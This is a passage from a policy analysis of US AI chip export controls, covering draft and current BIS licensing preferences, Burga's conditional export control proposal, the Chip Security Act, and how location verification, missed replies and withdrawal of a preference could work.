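Of the four preferences, the exemption for small installations came closest to rewarding a feature of the chips themselves. A company like Nvidia could have avoided needing a license by monitoring the chips after sale, provided its customer accepted the software. Reuters did not specify what the exporter had to monitor, so it is unclear whether this would have counted as location verification. Timed replies would qualify, but power and temperature readings would show only that a chip was running, not where it was.

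The software was meant to limit how the chips were used, which a location check can't do. Suppose a buyer ordered 900 chips for each of ten sites and then connected the sites to train one large model. Every chip could still be at its declared site. Software that blocked links between the sites would prevent the buyer from combining ten small exempt orders into one large system. However, the buyer would control the servers and might try to remove or alter the software, so the exporter's monitoring would also have had to detect tampering.

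As Reuters described it, the limit applied to the number of chips rather than their computing power. An installation of 999 H200s has a TPP of about 16 million, while one with 999 B200s has about 36 million, so a buyer would have had good reason to fill its exemption with the most powerful chips available. Either installation would also have exceeded the 12 million TPP threshold that BIS later set for its control on serving Chinese companies.

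Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help address diversion to China. But he thought its license requirements were too broad, and worried that the administration wanted them for negotiating leverage with allies rather than for security. The exemption would have been valuable because the requirements were so broad. A small Japanese buyer, for example, needed no license at the time but would have needed one under the draft unless it accepted monitoring, so the "preference" would have added a new condition to its purchase.

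The draft was in review for about two weeks. The Commerce Department withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to reconcile AI dominance with national security. Commerce had called the Biden framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

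The withdrawal isn't good evidence that officials rejected monitoring, because they dropped a much larger plan and none of the explanations reported at the time concerned the exemption for small installations. The withdrawal also meant that no exporter ever had to define what monitoring a customer's chips would involve, or persuade a customer to accept the software.

### Case-by-case review for China, January 2026

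Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications to export some chips to China case by case, instead of with a presumption of denial, if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

The policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but Nvidia's more powerful B200 does not.

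The chips must also travel from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States first. The same presumption applies to shipments to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so ByteDance's suppliers could get case-by-case review for a data center in China but not for one that ByteDance owned in Malaysia.

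Several of the conditions protect US customers' access to chips. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. It must also show that, for each product, the computing power it sends to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. A version made only for Chinese customers, as the A800 was, would have no US sales, so its limit would be zero.

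The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, describe the physical security at the buyer's site and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must promise not to pass on AI models trained on the chips to users it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

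Finally, an independent US laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can test samples from a batch instead of every chip. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed.

None of the conditions for the better review policy requires location verification or periodic usage reports. The list of remote users comes closest to usage reporting, but the exporter only has to provide it once, with the application. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include location checks.

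There is a reasonable case for leaving out location verification, because once BIS has approved a sale to a company in Shanghai, the main worry is who will use the chips. A commercial data center and a military laboratory in the same city would return almost the same ping times. Location verification could still expose a chip moved to another part of China, but BIS would need the customer checks in any case.

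BIS can attach further conditions to individual licenses, and US law generally keeps the details of those licenses confidential, so the published policy doesn't show whether particular H200 buyers have had to accept location checks or usage reports. In early March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported that national security requirements were delaying the shipments and might lead China to abandon the purchases. If so, the terms attached to a sale can offset much of the benefit of a more favorable review policy.

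BIS nevertheless predicted about 100 more license applications a year in the cost estimates that accompany the policy in the Federal Register, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial. The forecast suggests that the agency thinks a more favorable review policy can change exporters' behavior even when the license requirement stays in place.

### US-owned buyers, November 2026

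The preference in the November 2026 rule is stronger because it removes a license requirement altogether. It covers sales to US-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries to which the rule extended controls. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report these transactions.

Suppose two data centers in Johor are each waiting for 2,000 H200s. One belongs to a US company with no system for verifying location, and the other to a Malaysian company that has agreed to let several trusted servers check its chips every day. The US company's supplier can ship without a license as long as it files the reports, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for one and wait.

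US ownership offers some protection that a timed reply can't. If chips go missing, the government can pursue a parent company with staff, assets and other business in the United States, and the threat of losing that business should make the parent careful. But ownership doesn't show where a chip is, and a dishonest employee or reseller can still divert chips from a US company. The supplier's reports can show what it delivered and to whom, but the supplier may not know if the chips move afterwards.

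The exclusion doesn't lift the separate control on serving Chinese companies, so the supplier of a US-owned data center may still need a license because of the center's customers.

### What earns each preference

The table sets out what each preference mainly depends on, and whether the government still offers it.

| Preference | What mainly earns it | Role of location evidence | Status in December 2026 |
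|---|---|---|---|
| National validated end user | An approved buyer, possibly with its government's assurances | Applicant describes how it can verify the country | Rescinded without enforcement |
| Exemption for under 1,000 chips | Monitoring by the exporter and software on the buyer's system | Depends on what the exporter had to monitor | Withdrawn as a draft |
| Case-by-case review for China | A chip of limited performance, plus promises by the exporter and buyer | Not a condition | In force |
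| Exclusion for US-owned buyers | The buyer's nationality, plus reports by its supplier | Not what qualifies the buyer | In force |

Of the preferences in force, only the China policy depends on a property of the chip, its limited performance. An H200 gets the same treatment whether or not its location can be verified. The two preferences that might have favored verifiable chips are gone, so location verification does not currently qualify an exporter or buyer for any of these preferences.

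A Malaysian operator can still offer location evidence when its supplier applies for an ordinary license. Officials might find it persuasive, particularly if they would otherwise worry that the chips could end up in China. But without a published preference, the operator would have to pay for the verification system before knowing whether the evidence will bring an approval or a faster decision.

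A buyer's country often affects licensing more than anything the buyer can prove. After reports of the draft worldwide rule, Commerce said it preferred the model of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two countries that had promised to invest in the United States. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export control system. An operator with fully verified chips could therefore face tighter licensing because other companies in its country had evaded the controls.

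One surviving exception, for chip manufacturing, requires companies to track chips through records instead of location pings. It covers advanced chips that private companies outside Macau and the arms-embargoed group of countries need for development, production or storage. Under terms the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2025, exporters must be able to account for how many controlled items enter and leave each facility, and must update their records at least every six months. The exception doesn't cover chips used to train AI models, so it doesn't help a data center operator that wants chips for training.

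## Proposals for higher caps and lighter review, and the case for a mandate

The most detailed proposal for rewarding verifiable chips came from outside the government, in Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Institute for Progress, 2025). It would reduce the number of chips that a company in a higher-risk country could buy without a license, but keep the existing limit for chips with approved security features. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress, would instead require a security check on every controlled AI chip sold abroad.

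### Conditional export controls

Burga starts from a problem with blanket controls. When smugglers buy through third countries, BIS extends its license requirements to those countries, and honest buyers there also lose easy access to chips. US companies lose sales, and their customers have a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

Burga would make the restrictions depend on how hard a chip is to smuggle or misuse. BIS would announce which features qualify for easier treatment before they reach the market, so that chipmakers have a reason to develop them. Chipmakers already design products around export rules, as Nvidia did with the A800, and Burga wants the rules to encourage them to make chips more secure.

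The proposal would have amended License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities. LPP let each company in an eligible country receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200 and would have cost about $42.5 million in total. Any number of companies in one country could use the exception. Burga expected LPP to become the weakest part of the controls, because a smuggler can register a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars.

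The table shows how many chips a company could have received each year without a license under the proposal.

| Buyer | Chips without certification | Chips with high-security certification |
|---|---|---|
| Company linked to a higher-risk country | 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) | 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) |
| Company in another eligible country | 26,900,000 TPP | 26,900,000 TPP |

The higher-risk countries were those in groups D:1 and D:4, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Burga added those six because modeling suggested they might be hotspots for diversion. The lower cap would also have applied to those countries' companies abroad, so a Malaysian-owned data center in Poland could have received only 200 uncertified chips a year.

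BIS would certify a whole chip model at once, and the model would need at least one of two features:

- **A location check.** The exporter and BIS could confirm regularly, for example every month, that each chip had not moved to a prohibited destination. Burga gives timed replies to nearby servers as an example. Chipmakers could apply on this basis 60 days after BIS published the rule.
- **A limit on misuse.** The chip would become much less useful for prohibited activities, especially training powerful AI models. Chipmakers could apply on this basis after 10 months, because some of these features need more development.

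The chip would also have to resist tampering or show signs of it. Ideally, a smuggler who defeated the protection on one chip would still have to spend time or money on each of the others.

Offline licensing is one way to limit misuse. The chip runs at full performance only while it holds a valid digital license, and slows down if nobody renews the license. Unlike a location check, this could make a smuggled chip less useful even if investigators never found it. But a chip with secure offline licensing would qualify for the same 1,700 cap as one with location verification, and having both wouldn't raise the cap.

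The higher cap would matter only to buyers who want between 200 and 1,700 chips a year, so they are the customers who would push chipmakers to seek certification. A company in Malaysia that wanted 100 chips could buy them under the lower cap without certification, and one that wanted 10,000 would exceed both caps and need another route.

### Why the proposal lowers one cap instead of raising the other

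Suppose a smuggler wants 10,000 uncertified H100s within a year and plans to buy them through shell companies in Malaysia. The number of companies needed is

companies = chips wanted ÷ annual cap per company, rounded up

With a cap of 1,700, the smuggler needs 6 companies. With a cap of 200, it takes 50.

Even at $5,000 each, registering the extra 44 companies would cost $220,000, less than 0.1% of the $250 million that 10,000 chips would cost at Burga's price. It would be harder to make 50 new companies, each ordering up to 200 chips, look like genuine, unrelated businesses. Each would need an address, a bank account and a plausible reason for buying, and one careless link between them could expose the rest, but only if exporters and BIS look for such links. A smuggler could also use 10 companies and collect the chips over five years, although the chips would be less valuable by then.

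The smuggler could still buy 10,000 certified chips through six companies. If certification works, those chips will stop sending valid replies or lose much of their performance after they reach China. If it doesn't, the smuggler will have avoided the lower cap.

Burga designed the proposal with that failure in mind. If smugglers learned to defeat the checks, each shell company could obtain 1,700 chips, as before. Raising the cap for certified chips to 5,000 and leaving the cap for uncertified ones at 1,700 would also give chipmakers a reason to add security, but smugglers who defeated the checks could then obtain 5,000 chips through each shell company. If no chipmaker applied for certification under Burga's proposal, the only effect would be fewer unlicensed sales to higher-risk countries.

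The burden would fall on honest buyers. A Malaysian university that wanted 500 uncertified chips could have bought them freely under the original exception, but under the proposal it would have had to find certified chips or use a different licensing route. Burga acknowledges that other versions could loosen controls overall, and that BIS could set the cap for certified chips above or below 1,700. But looser treatment should be limited to allies and neutral countries, because China and Russia would have the motive and resources to defeat the security features.

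### What the design could attach to now

LPP, the exception that Burga wanted to amend, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed most of that rule in November 2026, almost certainly including LPP. Morrison Foerster's overview doesn't mention LPP, and the only Diffusion Rule exception it identifies as retained is the one for chip manufacturing.

Four of the five countries that BIS placed under a new license requirement in November (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were on Burga's list. BIS could write a new exception allowing non-US buyers there to receive up to 1,700 verified chips a year. This would resemble Burga's proposal but lose its main safeguard. These buyers now need a license for every advanced chip, so any exception would loosen the rules. If the verification failed, shell companies could get chips without the license they now need.

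A cap of 200 verified chips would reduce that risk. It would also fit better with the new control on data centers serving Chinese companies, which applies above 12,000,000 TPP. A buyer that used the full 1,700-chip cap would have more than twice that amount after one year. At 200 chips a year, the buyer would take almost four years to reach the threshold.

BIS could keep Burga's approach of tightening the rules on unverified chips in two other places:

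- **Newly listed countries.** If the Commerce Secretary added India to the list, for example, BIS could require a license only for purchases of more than 200 unverified chips a year. Verified chips would stay as easy to buy in India as they are today.
- **US-owned buyers.** Above a certain quantity, BIS could limit their exclusion from the license requirement to verified chips, which would add a check where the government now relies largely on ownership and paperwork.

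A more modest option is a presumption of approval for verified chips going to the five countries. The supplier would still have to apply, so BIS could refuse a buyer that looked like a shell company. Exporters can propose any of these changes while the November rule is open for comment.

### The Chip Security Act

FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urges support for the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead in the House. The bill's requirement would cover exports that need no license today, such as H200s sent to a Japanese company in Japan.

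The U.S. *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in May 2025, contains the clearest hint of a reward. It suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The passage only states Congress's view, so it would not have required the Commerce Department to speed up a license or raise a cap.

In July 2025, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) kept that statement and added something closer to a licensing preference. (An "ANS", or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces a bill's whole text.) Commerce would first require basic verification on every controlled chip and then study whether stronger features were worthwhile. If they were, it would have to develop incentives for companies to adopt them, "including by potentially developing expedited license processing procedures".

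The word "potentially" leaves the choice to Commerce, and the draft set no deadline for deciding an expedited application. The reward would also have been temporary, because Commerce would have had to make any stronger features it judged appropriate mandatory within two years of completing its study. A chipmaker that adopted them early might have had faster licensing only until its competitors adopted them too.

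The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on March 26, 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages clearly show that the committee gave Commerce more time and discretion, and none of them grants a licensing preference.

Huizenga then offered another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, would have Commerce "develop incentives" for adopting security mechanisms but drops the reference to expedited licensing. Within 210 days, Commerce would also send Congress any recommendations for allowing chips with these mechanisms into more countries. Congress or BIS would have to act on those recommendations before exporters could benefit from them.

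| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | Stronger features later | Easier treatment for exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | A nonbinding statement about shipments |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same statement, plus possible expedited licensing |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | Commerce may require them | None in the provisions Rehman quotes |
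| June 2026 amendment | One year | Commerce may require them | Unspecified incentives, plus recommendations about destinations |

The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. If that happened in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. Rehman calculates that stronger features might not become mandatory for about four years.

The later versions also accept periodic site audits, ping-based location verification or another method that Commerce approves as evidence. A US company that controls its chips securely might instead attest that it can account for all of them. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler with advance notice could borrow chips for the inspection or move incriminating equipment elsewhere.

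The June amendment lets Commerce vary the required method by region and by company. For example, Microsoft might submit an annual attestation for its chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian operator with the same chips might have to answer regular pings. That would make verification easier for a trusted company, but it wouldn't reward verification with easier licensing.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also gives little support to the idea that the bill would speed up approvals. The CBO expected the committee's version to increase the number of license denials. It estimated that the extra work for BIS would require 10 full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

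The estimate covers little of what verification would cost companies. CBO doesn't count new conditions on export licenses as a mandate on the private sector, because exporters have no presumption of approval. It counted only what companies that don't need a license would spend to give Commerce information.

### The committee vote and the defense bill

Bill Huizenga's office reported a 42–0 committee vote in *UNANIMOUS*, while Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no count. They may be describing different votes at the same meeting. In both accounts, the bill passed with bipartisan support. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment.

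Supporters have tried twice to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) proposed adding it to the previous year's defense bill, but the measure was still only a proposal when the committee took it up in 2026.

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Huizenga's June text was submitted as an amendment to the House version, which doesn't mean it was adopted. In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills under consideration for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite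 Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

### Should verification be required or rewarded?

The best argument for a mandate is that it covers chips that a licensing preference wouldn't affect. A preference gives buyers that are already exempt, such as Microsoft in Malaysia, no reason to verify their chips, and it gives a smuggler's front company no reason to choose verified chips if unverified ones are available. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military, and this argument supports checking all of them.

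Supporters also hope that verification will lead to faster approvals. This is more plausible under a preference, because BIS can distinguish verified orders from unverified ones. Under a mandate, every exported chip would have to be verified, so verification would not distinguish one exporter's applications from another's. Approvals would speed up only if BIS became more confident in exports generally and relaxed its rules, which the Chip Security Act would not require it to do.

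Some people who expect faster approvals also stand to profit from them. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells AI servers, said it would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool if that helped customers get approval. Companies that sell verification services would gain more directly, since either a mandate or a preference would bring them customers. Their support shows a market for verification, but it is weaker evidence that BIS would approve more exports.

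Critics worry that a mandate would reduce US chipmakers' sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to pass a defense bill that wouldn't harm the AI chip industry. Under a preference, a foreign buyer that dislikes monitoring could still apply for an ordinary license, but under a mandate its only alternative would be a chip from outside the US control system.

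The June amendment responds to this concern by having Commerce assess foreign competition every year and letting it waive the requirements. But a waiver would be hard to obtain. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that its other export powers haven't dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

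Distrust could reduce sales even if verification works well. Nvidia's assurance that its chips contain no tracking hardware or backdoors suggests it expected customers to ask. The sponsors have also tried to reassure buyers. The June amendment states that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to hardware. This falls short of a ban, because the amendment also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

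Foster's next plan may make buyers more suspicious. According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the system would check the license before the chip could connect. This resembles the offline licensing that Burga would reward, but Foster's version would be mandatory.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility are more convincing for ambitious features than for simple location checks. Burga makes a similar distinction in arguing that the government shouldn't require every security feature at once. Many features still need substantial research, and a blanket requirement could force companies to install ones that are too expensive, slow the chips down or don't work. A preference lets a chipmaker wait until a feature is ready, though the chipmaker must accept the lower cap until then.

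But Burga considers a mandate reasonable for mechanisms that engineers understand well and that current chips can already support, such as timed location checks. The disagreement with the bill's sponsors is smaller than it first appears, because the June amendment would require only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law and would leave stronger features to Commerce's discretion. Congress could require basic location checks everywhere, while BIS could offer a higher cap or faster review for chips that also have offline licensing.

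A preference would still be faster to introduce than a mandate. Burga's draft would have let chipmakers apply to have their location checks certified 60 days after BIS published the rule, while the bill gives Commerce up to a year to impose its first requirement. BIS can also create a preference under its existing powers, without waiting for Congress. Burga cites a 2016 encryption rule as a precedent for setting such conditions.

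## Certifying chips, handling missed replies and withdrawing the preference

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS attach conditions such as location checks to easier licensing, according to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Some of the agency's conditions already apply after delivery, such as its restrictions on remote access to H200s sold to China. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that members of their working group considered limits on overseas data centers "quite doable", because BIS can attach them to the export itself.

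BIS hasn't yet run a preference for verified chips, so this section uses a hypothetical order to explain what one would involve. Suppose BIS creates a license exception that lets each buyer in Malaysia receive up to 1,700 verified chips a year. A data center operator in Johor orders 1,600, in 200 servers with eight chips each. A US server maker exports them through a reseller in Singapore.

### Certifying the chip model

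Under Burga's draft, the chipmaker would ask BIS to certify a chip model before anyone placed an order. BIS would decide together with the other export control agencies, and it could fast-track later models that used a security feature it had already approved.

The chipmaker would have to prove that the feature works. Burga assigns this task to chipmakers because they know their own hardware and can pay for testing, whereas BIS lacks the staff to do it all. The Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could help BIS judge the results. Evidence would include test attacks by independent experts, rewards for people who find flaws, compliance with existing hardware security standards and a gradual rollout under real conditions. The chipmaker should also show that it would find out if someone defeated the feature after export.

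A demanding test of a location check would give the attackers several chips to take apart. They would try to copy a chip's secret key, then make a chip in one city answer as if it were in another. If they succeeded, they would try again on a second chip to see whether it took as long, because the draft says beating the protection should require time or money for each chip.

The draft sets no pass mark. Burga prefers to give BIS discretion because precise specifications can't be written for features that don't exist yet. But Burga thinks a fixed formula could work for timed location checks. A formula would help a chipmaker predict whether its product would pass before spending money on it.

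Burga contrasts model certification with the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception, which BIS created in October 2023. Exporters had to notify BIS and wait for an answer before using NAC to send certain less powerful AI chips to China. Burga calls this shipment-by-shipment process "cumbersome for BIS and industry alike", but gives no processing times or other figures to support this.

Certifying a chip model still saves paperwork. If customers place 500 orders for one model in a year, BIS makes one certification decision instead of 500 decisions on individual shipments. But the 500 reviews would also have given BIS 500 chances to notice a suspicious buyer. Certification confirms that a chip's location can be verified, but it doesn't screen the buyer. It also makes mistakes more serious, because if someone learns to copy the keys from a certified model, every chip of that model becomes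 suspect at once.

BIS could keep most of the saving by certifying each chip model once and requiring a notice for each shipment, with no waiting period. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that BIS could use its existing powers to require notices of AI chip exports, reexports and changes of ownership.

### From shipment to the first reply

The server maker would screen the operator, record each chip's serial number and send BIS the notice. The reseller would pass the same record on with the servers. If the reseller secretly sold 300 of the chips to someone else, BIS would expect 1,600 chips in Johor to reply, but only 1,300 would.

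Nobody can check the chips remotely until the operator switches them on, so the exception would need a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery. BIS could also require the exporter to ship the order in stages. If the exporter could ship the second 400 chips only after the first 400 had replied from Johor, a front company could disappear with 400 chips instead of 1,600. Staged shipments would also slow construction for honest operators.

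Once the servers containing the chips are running, the operator enrolls them. Trusted servers match each chip's first reply to its serial number and record the usual reply time. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to run the trusted servers, and exporters or operators to start the checks when BIS asks. This would cost the government little, but chipmakers would be checking on their own customers, so BIS or an outside auditor should get the original timing records as well as the list of passes and failures.

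An auditor might also visit the site at this stage. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the Super Micro indictment, the alleged smugglers put labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet and confirm serial numbers with a signed response from a powered-on chip.

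The auditor wouldn't need to test every server. If 20 of the 200 servers in Johor were replicas, testing 20 at random would give about an 89% chance of finding at least one replica.

### When a chip replies late or not at all

After enrollment, the trusted servers would check every chip on a schedule, such as once a month. A chip might reply too late to prove its location, or not reply at all.

If chips in Johor normally answer a server in Singapore within 1.5 milliseconds and one takes 25, that chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, including southern China. A congested network could cause the same delay. Burga's draft would have BIS focus on avoiding false negatives, in which a smuggled chip appears to be somewhere permitted. Under that approach, the chip would fail the check until it replied faster.

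Tang and Tran warn that false alarms are a particular problem near borders. Johor is so far from China that a chip there can reply quite slowly and still pass. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 1.5 milliseconds to show it was not in China. As a result, honest operators in Hanoi would fail far more often than those in Johor.

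A smuggler can stop a chip from replying by unplugging it. Burga argues that a missed reply would still be a useful warning, because BIS could concentrate on the chips that stopped replying and worry less about the rest. But chips also stop replying for innocent reasons, such as hardware failures, repairs and firewall changes. Some data centers have no internet connection and would need inspections from the start.

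The first response to a missed reply should take little effort. The trusted servers could keep trying to reach the chip for several days. The operator could then explain the problem and supply a repair record, and an auditor could ask to see the chip on live video. If that didn't settle the matter, BIS or the auditor could visit. Broken chips would be the hardest to account for, because they can't sign a reply. An auditor would have to examine them physically, and a smuggler might buy broken chips elsewhere to pass off as the missing ones.

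### How many false alarms BIS could handle

Suppose the preference covers 100,000 chips, and 1% of them fail to reply each month for innocent reasons. That gives

100,000 × 1% = 1,000 inquiries a month, or 12,000 a year

The 1% is an assumption, and a trial in working data centers would give a better figure. But at that rate, BIS officers couldn't investigate every silent chip themselves. According to the findings in a House bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, BIS officers made over 1,400 end-use checks in fiscal year 2024, covering all kinds of controlled goods in 60 countries, and BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. Each of those 11 officers would have about 90 silent chips to investigate every month, on top of existing work.

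BIS processed over 45,000 license applications in 2024, according to the same findings. One application can cover thousands of chips, so a preference that saved BIS a few hundred applications could create 12,000 inquiries.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2024. BIS has asked for 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, including 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. If those 40 joined the original 11, each officer would still have about 20 silent chips a month. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full $450 million request would close the agency's resource gap.

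BIS has also had trouble acting on the checks it already makes. In May, the Commerce Department's inspector general, Commerce OIG (2026), found that BIS lacked detailed procedures for end-use checks and that its staff didn't always create investigative leads after unfavorable ones. A June audit by Commerce OIG (2026) reported that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. Location checks would cover far more chips, but they would catch few smugglers if BIS didn't act on the warnings.

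BIS would open fewer inquiries if it grouped chips by server or site. The table shows how many it would open each month if it asked once about each group with at least one silent chip. The number depends on whether chips go silent together, as in a power cut, or independently.

| BIS opens one inquiry per | Number in the program | Inquiries if whole groups go silent | Inquiries if chips go silent independently |
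|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Server with 8 chips | 12,500 | 125 | About 970 |
| Site with 1,000 chips | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Grouping silent chips by server greatly reduces the number of inquiries after power cuts and network faults, but hardly reduces it for independent failures, because the 1,000 silent chips would be scattered across about 970 servers. Grouping by site limits the number to 100 in either case, though each inquiry may concern many chips. If BIS ignored sites where no more than 1% of chips were silent, a smuggler could take 10 chips from each of the 100 sites, or 1,000 in total, without prompting an inquiry.

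BIS could cut the load further by looking at how long each chip has been silent, because most outages end, while a smuggled chip is likely to stay silent. If chips went silent at random each month, only about 10 of the 100,000 would miss two months in a row. Permanent failures would add about 38 a month at the US supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year. An auditor could plausibly handle the resulting 50 or so cases a month, but waiting for a second missed reply would give smugglers an extra month.

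Even then, silence alone would be weak evidence against an operator. Suppose smugglers had diverted 100 of the 100,000 chips and all 100 went silent. Including the innocent cases, about 1,100 chips would be silent in the first month, and only 9% of them would have been smuggled. By comparison, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that less than a third of the State Department's completed checks on defense exports in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable. The State Department selects many of its cases because of warning signs, so a higher rate is unsurprising.

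According to the House bill's findings, inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake or deny them export privileges. An operator should have a chance to explain missing replies before it loses anything permanently.

### Who should lose the preference

Suppose the operator in Johor can't account for 80 chips. Under its existing rules, BIS can suspend or revoke a license exception without notice, and it can order the return of goods still in transit. It has no comparable way to recall the chips already in Malaysia, let alone any that have reached China.

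Withdrawal therefore works by threatening future purchases. An operator that plans to buy 1,600 chips every year has a strong reason to look after the first 1,600. A front company that intended to place only one order loses nothing, which is another reason to ship in stages. BIS used the same kind of threat in the November 2026 rule, under which existing data centers serving Chinese customers must get a license or "face future export restrictions".

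To slow down chips that had already arrived, BIS would need something like offline licensing, which the Chip Security Act wouldn't require.

For proven smuggling, BIS has harsher sanctions than suspending a preference. Under the November rule, foreign companies that help others evade it could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified US goods. BIS can also fine foreign resellers, and the Justice Department can prosecute them, although a trial may depend on extradition. Suspending a preference is quicker and requires less proof than these penalties, so BIS could use it while an investigation continued.

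The buyer is the obvious party to lose the preference, since it promised to keep the chips in Johor. But its owners could register a new company within days, so BIS would have to exclude the owners and their other companies too.

If chips go missing from several unrelated customers of the same reseller, BIS may do better to act against the reseller than the customers. It could bar the reseller from handling verified chips while letting those customers buy from someone else. But there are many small resellers, and a dishonest one could return under a new name.

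The exporter usually has the most to lose, because one server maker might use the preference for hundreds of customers. Suspending the exporter's preference over one bad operator would punish all its other customers. It would also go further than current liability law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them.

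Location replies could change what an exporter knows. Under BIS guidance, a warning sign in a transaction creates a duty to inquire. A server maker that saw 80 chips vanish in Johor and then sent more through the same reseller would find it hard to claim it didn't know. BIS could fairly suspend an exporter that ignored or concealed such warnings, but not one that reported them promptly. Burga's draft would require exporters to report evidence of tampering immediately. The Chip Security Act would also require them to report credible evidence of diversion or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

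If the fault is in the chip, BIS would need to revoke the chip model's certification instead. Burga's draft lets BIS do this at its discretion but has no rule for chips that buyers have already received. An honest operator could be left with 1,600 chips whose replies no longer proved their location, and would then need inspections to keep buying under the exception.

### Auditing customers as well as chips

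All 1,600 chips in Johor could reply on time every month while a company in Beijing rented them over the internet. Their combined computing power is about twice the November rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies, so the operator would need a license. But if the preference depended only on location, the operator would keep it even if it rented out the chips without that license.

BIS could close this gap by making continued eligibility depend on checks of the operator's customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose having private auditors confirm that exporters have screened their buyers properly. Auditors could also review an operator's screening of the companies that rent its chips.

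For cloud providers, Avellar and Grunewald would add a report twice a year on the computing each customer had used. The provider would calculate it from billing records and server logs:

computing used = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

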